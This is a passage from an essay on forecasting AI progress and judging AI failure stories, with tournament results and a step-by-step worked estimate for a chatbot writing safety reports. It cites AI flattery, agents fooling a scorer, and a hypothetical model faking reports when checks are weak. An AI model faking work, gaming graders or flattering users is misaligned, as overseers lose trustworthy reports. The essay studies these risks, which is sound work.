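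Several projects have done the forecasting part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses predictions from a survey that people can now take each year. The largest set of older forecasts comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved, including four about AI performance. The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to what happened.

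| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Under the logarithmic score, the olympiad result gives the experts a penalty of 2.45 and the superforecasters 3.77, compared with 0.69 for a 50% forecast. The participants also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did, so they weren't too cautious about technology in general. But nobody had rated how strange the questions sounded, so the results can't show whether strangeness made people underestimate AI.

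Four surprises are also weaker evidence than they seem, because rapid progress in language models could have caused all of them. Even when the claims are independent, a test needs many of them. Suppose forecasters give each of 20 strange claims a 5 per cent chance, so they expect one to come true. If the real rate is 15 per cent, there is still about an 18 per cent chance that at most one will come true. A hundred independent claims would usually be enough to reveal the difference.

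A low estimate for something that then happens wouldn't prove bias either. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey of 277 experts in August and September 2025. They gave AI a 10 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2027, and a 60 per cent chance by 2040. Events with a 10 per cent chance should happen one time in ten, so a success by 2027 would not by itself show bias. Some doubters also pointed out, reasonably, that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years and that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. Some forecasters may therefore have been predicting when someone would win the prize rather than when they would find a proof.

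Claims about AI failure are often vaguer than claims about mathematics. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how likely 11 traits were to appear in at least some advanced AI systems in 2043. Only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below an even chance. People could argue for years about whether the Hugging Face attack counts as such an action, unless they agreed on a rule beforehand.

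Some claims can never be scored. If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. A warning may also lead a company to change its training method, and then nobody finds out whether the original method would have failed. Researchers can instead ask forecasters to predict what experts will say later, but that is a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked what share of its panel would choose "rapid progress" in 2030 as the best description of AI's advance, and first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster could be certain that 20 per cent of the panel would choose it without thinking that rapid progress had a 20 per cent chance. The institute corrected this after criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

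Researchers also cannot just trust whoever has scored best so far. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risks. Researchers can score how well people judge the early steps of a failure story, but people's estimates for the later steps need separate support.

### A procedure for one failure story

A reviewer judging one story can't run an experiment on hundreds of people, but she can use parts of these tests. Suppose a company wants to use a chatbot trained on human ratings to write safety reports, and someone warns her by telling her the film version of the ratings story. The percentages below are illustrative.

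1. **State the claim so that someone could check it.** Within two years, the chatbot will fake parts of its reports more often when checks are weak, because it learned to pursue ratings.
2. **Write down a first estimate and the reason for it.** She writes "6 per cent, sounds like a film".
3. **List the steps in plain words, with the evidence for each.** The ratings sometimes reward something the raters don't want, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery (80 per cent). Training then produces a model that follows the ratings, which has some support from the experiment with o3, although its graders were software (30 per cent). The model fakes work when checks are weak, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did to fool a scorer (50 per cent). She crosses out the famous company and the adoring judges, which come only from the film plot.
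4. **Multiply, and give a range.** The three steps together come to 12 per cent. Rahwan and colleagues warn that figures about future technology can look more precise than they are, so she also tries the lowest and highest values she finds reasonable. With 60, 10 and 30 per cent the result is about 2 per cent, and with 95, 50 and 70 it is about 33.
5. **Compare the result with a more general claim.** She had given a 10 per cent chance that the reports would contain faked work for any reason at all. That can't be lower than the chance of faking for this particular reason, so she has to raise the 10 or lower the 12.
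6. **Explain any gap from the first estimate.** If her only reason for 6 per cent is still that the story sounds like a film, she should drop it. If she remembers that inspectors will check a random tenth of the reports thoroughly, that is a reason to lower the third step.
7. **Record a prediction and a date.** In a year, specialists will examine 200 reports in detail, half of them from tasks where the chatbot had been told to expect a thorough check. She writes down how many faked results she expects in each half before anyone looks.
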